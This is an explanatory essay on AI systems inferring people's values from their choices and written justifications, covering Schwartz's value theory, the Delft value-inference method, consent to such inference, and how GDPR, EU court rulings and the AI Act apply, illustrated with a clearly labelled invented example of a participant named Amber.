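# Consent, subjectivity and context shifts in inferring human values with AI systems

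## What does it mean for an AI system to infer someone's values?

Value inference is the task of working out which values matter to a person, and in what order, from what that person does and says. Social psychologists define a value as an abstract motivation, such as freedom or security, that guides a person's opinions and actions. Artificial intelligence researchers study value inference because they want AI systems to act in accord with human values, which requires some estimate of what a person's values are. Governments can also use it to understand which values lie behind the votes and comments they receive when they ask thousands of residents about a policy.

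*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) combines scattered work on value inference into one framework. Three problems remain unsolved: what would count as a person's consent to having their values inferred, who decides which value a sentence expresses, and how a system could detect that values it inferred earlier no longer apply.

### Values and value rankings

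*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions of "value" and finds no agreement on what kind of thing a value is. Some theorists call it a belief, others a conception, a principle or a conviction. Theorists agree much more on what values do, which is to guide behaviour by making certain actions or outcomes seem desirable to a person or group.

Much of the AI research borrows its account of values from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features that many theorists ascribe to values, and two of them matter most for inference. People order their values by importance, and the trade-off among all the relevant values guides what they do. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve a person's tradition, conformity,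 security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. An observer therefore learns rather little from knowing only which values someone holds. Two people who both care about freedom and safety can take opposite sides on a mask mandate because they rank the two differently. This order is a person's value ranking, which papers in the field also call "value preferences" or a "value system".

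Schwartz derived ten basic values from needs that he takes to be universal: those of individuals as biological organisms, those of people who must coordinate with one another, and those of groups that must survive. The ten are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where values that one action can easily serve together, such as conformity and tradition, are neighbours, and values that conflict, such as conformity and self-direction, are far apart.

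Schwartz built questionnaires to measure this ranking, and *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four of them. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and mark how much each person is like them. Researchers derive the ranking by comparing a respondent's ratings across the ten values. Nine in ten respondents finish the 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire used in the European Social Survey in two to five minutes. However, this version is imprecise for a single person because it has only about two items per value, and the average reliability of its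 value scores (how well answers about the same value agree, with a maximum of 1) is 0.57. The newest version has 57 items and an average reliability of 0.77.

Schwartz meant his values to hold across situations, which is why the standard questionnaires mention no particular setting. Researchers can instead identify and define context-specific values for one kind of decision. For example, a municipality planning its energy supply could ask residents to weigh security against self-direction, or energy independence against landscape preservation. Enrico Liscio, a computer scientist, contrasted these two choices in his doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), and conjectured that residents would find the second easier to make and officials would learn more from it.

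### From behaviour to a ranking

The 2023 framework has three processes: identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's ranking of them, and aggregating the rankings of a group. In the dissertation, Liscio made labelling texts a separate step and moved aggregation out of the core sequence, because he wanted to produce one person's ranking. The combined sequence, with data collection first, is as follows.

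| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect behaviour | People making a decision | Their choices and justifications |
| Identify values | Many people's texts about that kind of decision | A list of relevant values |
| Label | The list, plus each person's texts and choices | Value labels |
| Estimate | One person's choices and labels | That person's value ranking |
| Combine | Everyone's rankings and a rule for weighing them | One or more group rankings |

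This behaviour consists mostly of choices, such as a vote, a purchase or a way of solving a problem. A choice alone is weak evidence of someone's values, so the Delft researchers also collect justifications, the reasons people give for a choice in their own words. Their main source is a type of Dutch survey called a participatory value evaluation, in which respondents choose among policy options and may explain why. One ran from 29 April to 6 May 2020, during a partial lockdown, and asked which COVID-19 measures the government should relax first. A respondent who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

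That survey produced some 59,000 usable comments, too many for anyone to read in full. Liscio and his co-workers developed a method called Axies for this second step. Three people read comments separately, and after each comment they may add a value to their own list. Software chooses the next comment to differ as much as possible from those the group has already read, and a reader stops when new comments no longer change the list. The three then merge their lists, two values at a time, starting with the most similar pair. Reading took a little over an hour per person and merging about two hours. Two groups went through the COVID-19 comments independently. One ended with nine values: mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, and autonomy. The other group's list differed, but when crowd workers applied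 both lists to the same comments, every value on it overlapped with at least one of these nine.

For making policy, such context-specific lists are probably better than Schwartz's ten values. Two raters with a policy background judged how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences on each value, and the context-specific values scored well above Schwartz's for both COVID-19 and energy policy. Seventy-two crowd workers also found context-specific values in the comments more often than Schwartz's, and agreed more about them. This evidence is limited, because two raters is a very small panel and agreement among the crowd workers was low with either list. The workers also found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's, which have been refined over decades.

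In the labelling step, an annotator, either a person or a model, marks which value on the list a text expresses. Older programs look for words that signal a value. Newer ones are language models that researchers train on human-labelled texts, so even machine labels depend on human interpretation. Choices between policy options can also be labelled, but someone must first decide which value each option serves.

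Estimation turns a person's labels and choices into a ranking of their values. The simplest method is to count how often each value comes up. A more ambitious method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for goals that would make the person's observed actions sensible. Its weakness is that people also act foolishly or by mistake, and Liscio and colleagues cite work which found that a person's values and degree of rationality cannot both be inferred from the same behaviour. The dissertation combines choices with justifications and gives priority to the justification when the two conflict.

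The last step applies only where a group must decide together, and its result depends heavily on the rule used. If five people rank nine values, four might put autonomy first and one might put it ninth. What the framework calls a utilitarian rule stays close to the majority and leaves autonomy first. An egalitarian rule minimizes the largest distance from any participant, so it puts autonomy fifth, four places from where each person ranked it. Liscio and colleagues suggest computing several group rankings when people fall into distinct clusters, and warn that one false report can shift an egalitarian result considerably. If the dissenter lied and really puts autonomy first, an honest report would move autonomy from fifth to first under the egalitarian rule and change nothing under the utilitarian one.

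### Why not simply ask?

Inferring values is much more complicated than giving someone a five-minute questionnaire. The usual defence has two parts, the first of which is that general questions get hypothetical answers. A person who rates safety as very important has not had to give anything up for it. Liscio and colleagues argue that such answers are often incomplete and do not reflect what people do in real life. They base this on an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues (2018), who compared hypothetical judgements with real behaviour in trolley-type moral dilemmas, where harming one party spares several others.

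People may also not know what they value, because values are largely implicit. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist who wrote the questionnaires, agrees. He says that the effect of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that values come to mind when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. If he is right, someone's values are easier to observe when they face a hard, concrete choice than when they are given a list of abstract nouns.

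This second objection only partly applies to the portrait questionnaire. Schwartz points out that rating abstract terms assumes respondents have direct access to their own values, whereas the portraits assume only that they can recognise themselves in a description of someone else. He adds that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about a specific setting, such as work. The case against asking people about their values is therefore weaker than AI papers tend to suggest. However, Liscio cites a comparison in which values drawn from people's free writing, including Facebook posts, covered real-world behaviour better than values from questionnaires such as Schwartz's survey.

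But behaviour is ambiguous too, and Schwartz describes a similar problem with opinion surveys. He calls it "hazardous" to infer basic value priorities from answers on specific issues, because several values can lie behind one opinion. In his example, someone who picks the protection of free speech as the most important goal for society is most likely open-minded and tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. The remedy he describes is to ask about a great many issues and look for a consistent pattern, which may not exist.

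The same value can also lead people to opposite choices. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two residents who disagree about a polluting factory, though both appeal to the good of the community. One defends the factory because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because it poisons the surroundings. A program given only their votes would wrongly infer that their values conflict.

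This reply is strongest against inference from choices alone. Justifications help, since the free-speech voter and the factory's defender would presumably reveal their values once they explained their reasons. But a justification is also a self-report, and can be as incomplete or self-flattering as any other answer. Its only advantage is that it concerns a decision the person has just made. Asking people about their values and inferring them therefore differ less than they first appear to. Liscio and colleagues largely accept this. They do not expect a program to infer values from behaviour unaided, and they want the system to take its estimate back to people and ask specific questions, such as why they chose one option over another.

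### Amber's three votes

In their example, a woman named Amber takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. Participants discuss proposals and vote on them, and each has a software agent that estimates how they rank their values. Amber's estimated ranking differs noticeably from the group's, so her agent looks for the reason. The list of values may lack one she cares about, or the system may have misread her behaviour. Amber may also dispute the difference itself, in which case the fault may lie in how the system combined the rankings. The agent can show her which values it found in her arguments and ask her to justify a particular vote.

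The paper doesn't include any votes or statements from Amber, so the three examples in this table are invented, though two of the proposals are from the Dutch survey and the labels are from the list of nine values above.

| Proposal | Amber's vote (invented) | Her justification (invented) | Value labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes allow visitors again | For | "Dad has been alone for nine weeks. He's old enough to decide if a visit is worth the risk." | Mental health; autonomy |
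| Restaurants reopen | Against | "The wards are full. Dinner out can wait." | Safety and health |
| All restrictions end for people who are immune | Against | "People would catch it on purpose to get out of the rules." | Safety and health |

By label count, safety and health ranks first for Amber with two points, and mental health and autonomy tie for second with one each. The remaining six values have no points, which is hard to interpret. Amber never mentions economic security, for example, but the count doesn't show whether that is because she cares little about it or because, perhaps, she has a steady job and none of the three proposals made her think of money.

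Even this small example raises a question of consent before the counting starts. Amber came to the site to vote on restaurants and nursing homes, and she gave reasons so that officials would understand her votes. She may not have agreed to let a program use them to rank her values. Liscio and colleagues hold that the inference is legitimate only if participants consent to it and have dissent channels through which they can contest the result. They acknowledge that how to represent consent and dissent in a computer system is an open challenge.

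Amber's result also depends on how an annotator read one sentence. The annotator took her third justification as worry about infection and labelled it "safety and health". Another might read it as irritation at people who dodge the rules and label it "conformity". Both readings are fair, but under the second, safety and health drops to one point and ties with mental health, autonomy and conformity, so Amber no longer has a single top value.

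Suppose, finally, that Amber approves every label and the ranking is correct for the spring of 2020. Liscio and colleagues note that someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic. If the same officials consult residents two years later about security cameras in the town centre, and the system still uses Amber's old ranking, it will predict that she favours the cameras. Her second justification, that dinner out could wait because the wards were full, gives a reason to doubt that prediction.

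## What would count as consent to having one's values inferred?

Consent is permission that makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible, such as taking someone's bicycle. Healey (2022) notes in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that philosophers most often explain this power by autonomy, saying that consent matters because it lets people control what others may do to them. Amber allowed officials to read her comments by posting them, but this permission does not obviously cover ranking her values or using the ranking later.

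The case for asking Amber's permission rests on how the program differs from a neighbour who reads her comments. The neighbour will also form a view of what she values, and nobody thinks the neighbour must ask first, so one could object that inference needs no permission at all. But the program ranks everyone who comments and keeps a record, and the officials who hold the record make decisions about her.

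### Testing value inference against the usual conditions

A "yes" counts as consent only under certain conditions. Ethicists who write about medicine and research generally require five: the person must be competent to decide, receive the relevant information, understand it, agree voluntarily, and be able to withdraw. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), the computer scientist Munindar Singh lists nine criteria that largely overlap with these but don't include the ability to withdraw. The person must communicate the consent, act without coercion, be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention, and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. They must also meet any statutory requirement, such as a minimum age, and the party asking must neither mislead them nor hold power over them.

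Competence is the easiest condition for Amber to meet. An adult who can follow a debate about nursing homes can decide whether a program may analyse her comments. Patients who can no longer decide for themselves don't meet this condition, even though doctors may badly need to know what these patients value.

Informing Amber is harder, because nobody can tell her in advance how the program will rank the nine values. This alone does not make her consent invalid, since patients agree to blood tests without knowing the results. But patients can find out beforehand what a test measures, and Amber can't if the organisers use the Delft method, because it draws the list of values from participants' comments, so the list does not exist yet when she writes hers.

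The later uses of her ranking are also undecided. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, describe this problem for data mining in general in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM). They argue that companies cannot give notice in advance, because new products and services depend on uses nobody has anticipated. Officials who ranked residents' values in 2020 to decide on lockdown rules could hardly have told them that the rankings would be used in a consultation on security cameras in 2022.

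People might not understand even a complete notice. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to digest leaves out details that matter, but including them would confuse even sophisticated users. For *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, Van Schaik and Renaud (2025) interviewed 13 unemployed people in the UK about what they want from online consent forms, then surveyed 204 people, half of them unemployed. From the interviews they identified five aims: control, fairness, less uncertainty, avoiding loss and minimising effort. Survey respondents gave the most weight to minimising effort, which suggests that few would welcome a longer explanation.

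Consent to value inference poses its own difficulty because people's values are largely implicit. Amber may think she is agreeing to a summary of things she already knows about herself. If so, she doesn't realise that the result may surprise her, which is relevant to her consent. An organiser could tell her this in one sentence.

Whether Amber agrees voluntarily depends on what she would lose by refusing. If the site counts only the votes of people who accept the analysis, she has to give up either her say over lockdown rules or her control over the ranking. Singh's criterion about power is relevant because the people asking for her consent also govern her. Van Schaik and Renaud raise a similar worry about unemployed people, who may not realistically be able to refuse when money depends on their consent. Officials can mostly remove this problem by letting people vote and comment without having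 their values inferred, though the rankings they collect will then be less representative.

Withdrawing consent is partly a technical problem. Suppose Amber agrees and changes her mind a month later. The operator can delete her comments and her ranking. But if researchers have used her comments to train the language model that labels everyone else's, the surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them. One person's withdrawal can also change a group ranking. If the lone dissenter in the earlier example of five people withdrew, the egalitarian rule would put autonomy first again. Deleting the dissenter's data would not undo any policy that officials had already based on the old ranking.

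### People who never agreed

Even if organisers solved all these problems, so that everyone who agreed did so freely and with full understanding, Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that the people who refused still wouldn't be protected. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Its analysts identified the distinctive shopping habits of the few customers who had used its baby shower registry, then searched for similar purchases in other customers' records. Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for this situation, in which a small group's disclosures allow a company to infer the same thing about people who disclosed nothing.

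The same could happen with values. Suppose that 10,000 residents vote on the three COVID-19 proposals, and 2,000 of them let a program read their justifications and rank their values. Of those 2,000, 500 voted exactly as Amber did, and 400 of the 500 put safety and health first. Amber refused the analysis, but her votes are still on record. The operator can therefore estimate, without reading a word she wrote, that there is an 80% chance that safety and health is her top value. (All these numbers are invented.)

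The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the people who consent resemble those who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum say that one person's refusal matters less as the consenting group approaches a representative sample. It may be reasonable to expect a representative sample for shopping habits, but this is more doubtful for values, since people may refuse to have their values ranked precisely because they care more about autonomy or privacy than those who accept.

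Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that consent "loses its practical import" once analysts can generalise from a small group to everyone. They are right that operators can do this, but the ability doesn't entitle them to do it. Amber cannot stop a program from learning a general pattern from other people, who were free to share their reasons. The operator can still respect her refusal by not applying that pattern to her votes. For her refusal to cover her votes, the organisers have to ask for permission to infer her values by any means. If they ask only to collect and analyse her comments, the operator would still be free to use her votes.

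### How software could represent consent

A software agent meant to respect Amber's refusal needs some way to represent it. Singh found in 2022 that AI researchers had not studied this, and that systems applied consent without being able to reason about it. The usual practice in computing is "notice and choice", in which an organisation discloses what information it takes and asks the person to agree. Singh traces this doctrine to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy and considers it a poor model, because people accept whatever terms they see when the terms are complex and they cannot negotiate.

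Singh's own contribution is to analyze what consent is. Theorists disagree about whether it is a state of mind or an act of communication. The first view leaves unclear how Amber's private decision could give officials a permission they have never heard about, and the second leaves unclear why a mistaken click shouldn't count. Singh treats the two elements as separate standards that valid consent must meet. He also cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. If Amber clicks "accept" by mistake and officials then rank her values, they wrong her because she never really consented, but they aren't culpable because they believed that she had.

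If consent were purely a state of mind, a program could infer from Amber's comments that she wouldn't object to having her values ranked, and treat that inference as her consent. Requiring her to communicate her consent rules this out.

Singh left open how to express his criteria in a form that software can use. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) proposes such a form. It defines consent as an action that removes the normal consequences of infringing a norm that protects something belonging to the person consenting. Each instance of consent has five parts. The paper's main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos without consent, in breach of an Illinois law. The right-hand column is an invented example that applies the same form to Amber.

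| Part | Facebook | Amber |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | A user | Amber |
| Receiver | Facebook | The consultation platform |
| Action | Scan an uploaded photo | Rank her values from her comments |
| Stated goal | Suggest a tag | Inform the decision on lockdown rules |
| Agreed norms | Facebook may scan the photo until the user deletes the account. If it does, it must suggest a tag. | The platform may rank her values until the consultation closes. If it does, it must report the ranking to the officials deciding on those rules. |

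The agreed norms don't allow Facebook to store biometric data, so the general prohibition still applies and the software can detect the violation. A change to any of the five parts creates a new consent. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a shopping site that recommends products based on a user's past behaviour, deduces that she is pregnant, and recommends pregnancy products before she has said she wants them. In their view, this goes beyond what she agreed to. By the same rule, the platform could not reuse Amber's ranking for the consultation on security cameras, because that is a different goal. This rule is the model's most useful feature for value inference because it prevents an old permission from covering new uses.

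The model handles withdrawal less well. Consent starts in negotiation, which either fails or makes the consent active. Active consent can then end in four ways: it expires unused, someone withdraws, the parties honour it, or someone violates it. With only the two norms in the table, the consent ends as soon as the platform has ranked Amber's values, because the platform has then either kept its commitment or broken it. Amber can therefore withdraw only before the ranking. She could negotiate an extra norm, such as a duty to delete the ranking on request, but the model cannot represent what a trained program retains afterwards.

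The model also describes an action by what becomes true once someone performs it. This format can adequately express that the platform has ranked Amber's values, but not which ranking it produced, unless the parties write a separate condition for each result that Amber would mind.

A further problem is that everything in the model has exactly one owner. Amber wrote the justification for her vote on nursing homes, but it is about her father, who never used the site. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) lists consent among several parties as future work and gives the example of a group photo that people disagree about posting.

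The evidence for the model so far is mainly nine worked cases, all variations on the Facebook example, which show that its rules give definite answers. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet run user studies. A master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, tests the model in simulations of software agents, but simulations can't show whether the model's answers match what people believe they have agreed to.

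### Hypothetical consent and the circle it creates

Liscio and colleagues suggest that value inference could improve consent. A system that has inferred Amber's values could check whether something she has agreed to fits them. For instance, if she clicked through terms that let a marketing firm analyse her comments, the system could warn her that this conflicts with the importance she gives to autonomy.

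This idea comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who was writing about why citizens must obey a government. John Locke had answered that they consent to it. Since few people do so explicitly, he added that merely living in a country counts as tacit consent. As Singh summarises Pitkin's objection, this makes the concept empty, because the government then rules those who consent and those who don't in exactly the same way. In *Obligation and Consent—II* (1966), Pitkin proposed that the obligation to obey depends on the character of the government, whether or not anyone has consented. The question is whether the government is such that, in Pitkin's words in *Obligation and Consent*, "you ought to consent to it". She answers it by asking what authority a group of rational people would have given a government they were founding.

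Liscio and colleagues change this test considerably by asking about the values of one particular person. Pitkin asks about the government and about rational people in general, and she does not treat an individual's reaction as decisive. She notes in a footnote that a three-year-old may feel outraged at not being allowed to drink detergent. Liscio and colleagues' version is closer to that of one of Pitkin's critics. *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*, a 1989 article in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*, calls her concept unclear and reformulates it as "subjective" hypothetical consent, which requires the sovereign to account for citizens' own preferences.

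The change makes the test circular when the act being tested is value inference itself. To check whether ranking Amber's values fits her values, the system must first infer them, which it is not allowed to do without her consent. Pitkin's own test does not have this problem, because one can judge whether a government is just without knowing what Amber cares about.

This circularity is vicious only if someone uses fit with a person's values as a substitute for asking them. Liscio and colleagues say that consent is "not merely" a matter of seeking permission, and they also hold that participants must consent to the inference. On the most natural reading, a person first gives ordinary permission, and the system then uses what it learns to check later acts. That isn't circular, but the first permission still has to meet the usual conditions without any help from the test, and the person gives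 it before anybody knows the result.

Even for later acts, the test has two weaknesses. First, a program that has misread Amber will also misjudge what she would accept. If it wrongly concludes that she cares little about autonomy, it will expect her to have few objections to its further use of her data. Second, the list of values may leave out one that matters. The nine values from the Dutch COVID-19 comments include autonomy and conformity but not privacy, presumably because privacy had little to do with reopening restaurants. Privacy matters a great deal to whether a program may keep a record of what Amber cares about, so even an accurate ranking made for lockdown policy cannot answer that question.

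### Asking in stages

The most promising way to avoid the circle is to ask for consent more than once. Amber could first allow a program to rank her values and show the result only to her. Once she has seen it, she could decide whether officials may have it, and they would have to ask again before using it for anything else. She would still make her first decision without fully knowing what the ranking would show, but little would depend on it compared with the decision to share the ranking.

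The most obvious drawback of staged consent is that every further request takes effort, the burden that van Schaik and Renaud's respondents most wanted to reduce. Van Schaik and Renaud also cite other researchers who think consent works best when requests are rare. People asked about every use would probably click through without reading, so it would be more sensible to ask only when the ranking is about to reach new people or serve a new purpose. Another drawback is that Amber cannot unlearn her ranking once she has seen it. Some people may not want a program's account of what they care about, and even people who have signed a consent form can feel exposed by the result.

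The first stage is safer if the program runs on Amber's phone and sends nothing out. This is like taking a personality test in private, so she has much less to consent to. Her control then depends on a technical barrier as well as the operator's promise. However, the program still needs a model trained on other people's labelled comments, and those people had to consent too. Keeping the ranking on her phone also doesn't stop anyone from making the 80% guess from her votes. And if the aim is to inform policy, the ranking, or at least a total that includes it, must eventually leave the phone.

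Liscio and colleagues propose letting people review their inferred values before a system uses them. This would let Amber catch plain errors, such as a label that doesn't fit what she meant, but her approval would be weaker as evidence of consent. If her values are implicit, she may accept a plausible ranking because she has nothing to compare it with. She may also think the ranking is right but not want anyone else to see it, so a review screen should ask about accuracy and permission separately.

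### Is consent the right test?

Nissenbaum's own theory of privacy, contextual integrity, gives consent a much smaller role. On this view, people share information in particular settings, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms. Sharing is appropriate when it follows those norms, and consent is at most one part of them. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer.

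Barocas and Nissenbaum support this with a comparison to medicine. Experts and review boards examine whether a procedure's benefits justify its risks before a patient or research subject sees a consent form, and they reject some procedures. Data processing has relied on consent alone, so almost any practice becomes acceptable once people have clicked "agree".

This theory gives fairly clear answers to several hard cases in Amber's consultation. People comment in order to influence a policy, so counting how often each value appears across all the comments seems to fit the setting, but selling individual rankings to a political campaign does not seem to fit, even if the terms mention it. The theory also protects people who refuse, because a norm against profiling individual participants applies whether or not they have signed anything. Like Pitkin's original test, it avoids the circle because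 we can use it to judge the practice without knowing Amber's values.

The main difficulty is that value inference is too new to have settled norms. Residents have expectations about who reads their comments, but probably none about software that ranks their values. Nissenbaum judges new practices by whether they serve the purposes of the setting, but people disagree about those purposes. Officials might say that a consultation exists to find out what residents care about, in which case ranking everyone's values serves it, while Amber might say that it exists to let her vote on restaurants and nursing homes.

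Norms also describe what is acceptable in general, but Amber may reasonably want something else. If most residents see nothing wrong with the rankings, contextual integrity gives her little basis for keeping her own values out of them. A consent requirement would let her refuse without having to show that the practice is bad. Barocas and Nissenbaum also see a role for consent, but they want a prior judgement about which choices organisations may put to people at all. In Amber's case, the officials could count values across anonymous comments without asking each person, but they should not even ask her to agree to the sale to a campaign. Ranking her individually falls between these two cases, and she should decide whether they may do it.

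## What do law and current practice require before values are inferred?

European data protection law sets a strict standard for consent but lets organisations use personal data without consent in many situations. The officials in Amber's consultation might therefore meet their legal duties without asking her permission to rank her values.

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its text on EUR-Lex defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including preferences and interests. Under these definitions, a value ranking stored next to Amber's name is personal data, and a program that produces it is profiling her.

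### Consent under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* points out that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not enough. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If the request is part of a longer document, it must be in plain language and clearly separate from the rest. A sentence about value ranking in the middle of a consultation's terms of use would not meet that last requirement.

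These rules cover most of the conditions that ethicists set for consent. Under them, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If Amber withdrew, the officials would have to delete her ranking, unless they had another legal ground for keeping it, but they would not have to reopen the lockdown policy.

However, consent is only one of six legal grounds in Article 6. Another covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest, and a public body running a consultation would probably rely on that. The GDPR's introductory recitals discourage public authorities from relying on consent, because people may not feel free to refuse them. Singh raised the same worry about power, but here it leads officials to look for a different legal ground, so Amber may not be asked for her consent at all.

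They would still have to show that ranking individuals is necessary. It is probably not necessary if they only want to know which values residents mention most, since they could learn that from an anonymous count.

The officials also have duties that don't depend on consent. They must tell Amber the purpose when they collect her comments, and tell her again before using them for a different purpose. If she consented to the first use, her consent covers only that purpose. If they relied on their public task, they may reuse the data for a compatible purpose. They judge compatibility by the link between the two purposes, the setting in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for her and the safeguards. Using a lockdown ranking to predict her opinion of security cameras would probably fail this test, because the two subjects have little in common and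 the prediction could misrepresent her. Statistics about all residents would be easier to justify, since statistical purposes count as compatible under the GDPR if there are suitable safeguards.

Amber can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the ranking. She can also have inaccurate data corrected, though the regulation gives no test for when a value ranking is inaccurate.

### Is a value ranking sensitive data?

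Article 9 gives extra protection to several kinds of data, including data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Other exceptions cover data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and processing that a law authorises for research or for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 9 does not list values, so the officials need to know whether a ranking reveals any of the kinds of data it does list.

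The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted "revealing" broadly. In C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The Court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data because readers can deduce his sexual orientation from it, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

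Case C-252/21 (2023) arose after the German competition authority challenged Meta's practice of linking Facebook users' accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that Article 9 applies if data about these visits can reveal a protected trait, whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was looking for it. The Court added that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set.

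These rulings establish that an inferred political opinion can get the same protection as a stated one, but they leave open how strongly a piece of data must point to a protected trait. The following table applies the rulings to invented records.

| Record | Does Article 9 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of which party Amber votes for | Yes | It is an inferred political opinion, even if it is wrong. |
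| Her vote against reopening restaurants | Probably | It gives her view of a disputed government policy. |
| A ranking with Schwartz's "tradition" first | Unclear | Tradition includes religious customs, but also family and cultural ones. |
| A ranking with "safety and health" first | Unclear | People of any party or religion could have the same ranking. |

All rankings arguably need protection because values guide political opinions, so an analyst with enough other data could use Amber's ranking to guess her politics. But if a weak statistical link were enough, a postcode or newspaper subscription would also be sensitive, and Article 9 would cover almost everything. The Court has not said how to distinguish these cases.

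A ranking might instead count as a philosophical belief itself. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, held in *Campbell and Cosans* (1982) that a conviction needs a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. Pacifism would qualify. A list of nine values in order of how often Amber mentioned them probably would not, because it isn't a view about anything. A detailed profile explaining why she puts autonomy before security would come closer to qualifying.

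The exception for public data is also of limited use to the officials. In C-252/21 the Court held that people make their activity on a website manifestly public only if they have clearly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. Amber's comments may meet that standard if anyone can read them. But she did not publish the ranking, and in C-446/21 (2024) the Court held that a man had not allowed Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation by mentioning it at a public event. That ruling suggests that when someone publishes a comment, the exception does not cover everything else an analyst can learn about them on the same topic, although the ruling did not concern inferences from the public statement itself.

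An organisation that wants to be safe should therefore treat individual value rankings as sensitive and ask for explicit consent.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have removed much of the uncertainty by reducing protection. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a protected trait, so traits deduced by profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that infers an employee is ill because their phone is at a health clinic every few lunchtimes. Under the draft, this inference would have lost its special protection. A ranking of someone's values would almost certainly have fallen outside Article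 9 too.

The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved", as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The published version instead added an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. It is meant for sensitive data that end up in a system incidentally, so it would be a poor fit for a program designed to infer what people believe.

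The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the current definition of personal data and add safeguards to the AI exception, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. A new Article 88bis on AI is more controversial. According to noyb, a privacy group that opposes the change, companies that train or use AI would be presumed to have a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data, including old posts and chats, and would not need consent, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports.

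If noyb is right, the change would matter a great deal to a company that infers customers' values from their messages. It would do less for Amber's officials, because Article 6 currently bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. A legitimate interest also does not by itself lift the prohibition in Article 9. The change is not yet law. In late November 2026, negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

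### The AI Act and California

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which might seem to cover value inference, prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer certain traits, including political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. Biometric data are measurements of the body or of physical behaviour, such as facial features, voice or gait. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

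The AI Act's ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions does not cover inference from text. A company may not analyse the faces in people's photos to guess their politics, but analysing the captions under those photos is subject only to the GDPR and the Act's other rules. This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect people's control over what they reveal than as a limit on what companies learn. People choose their captions and cannot easily change their faces, but captions are probably better evidence of their beliefs.

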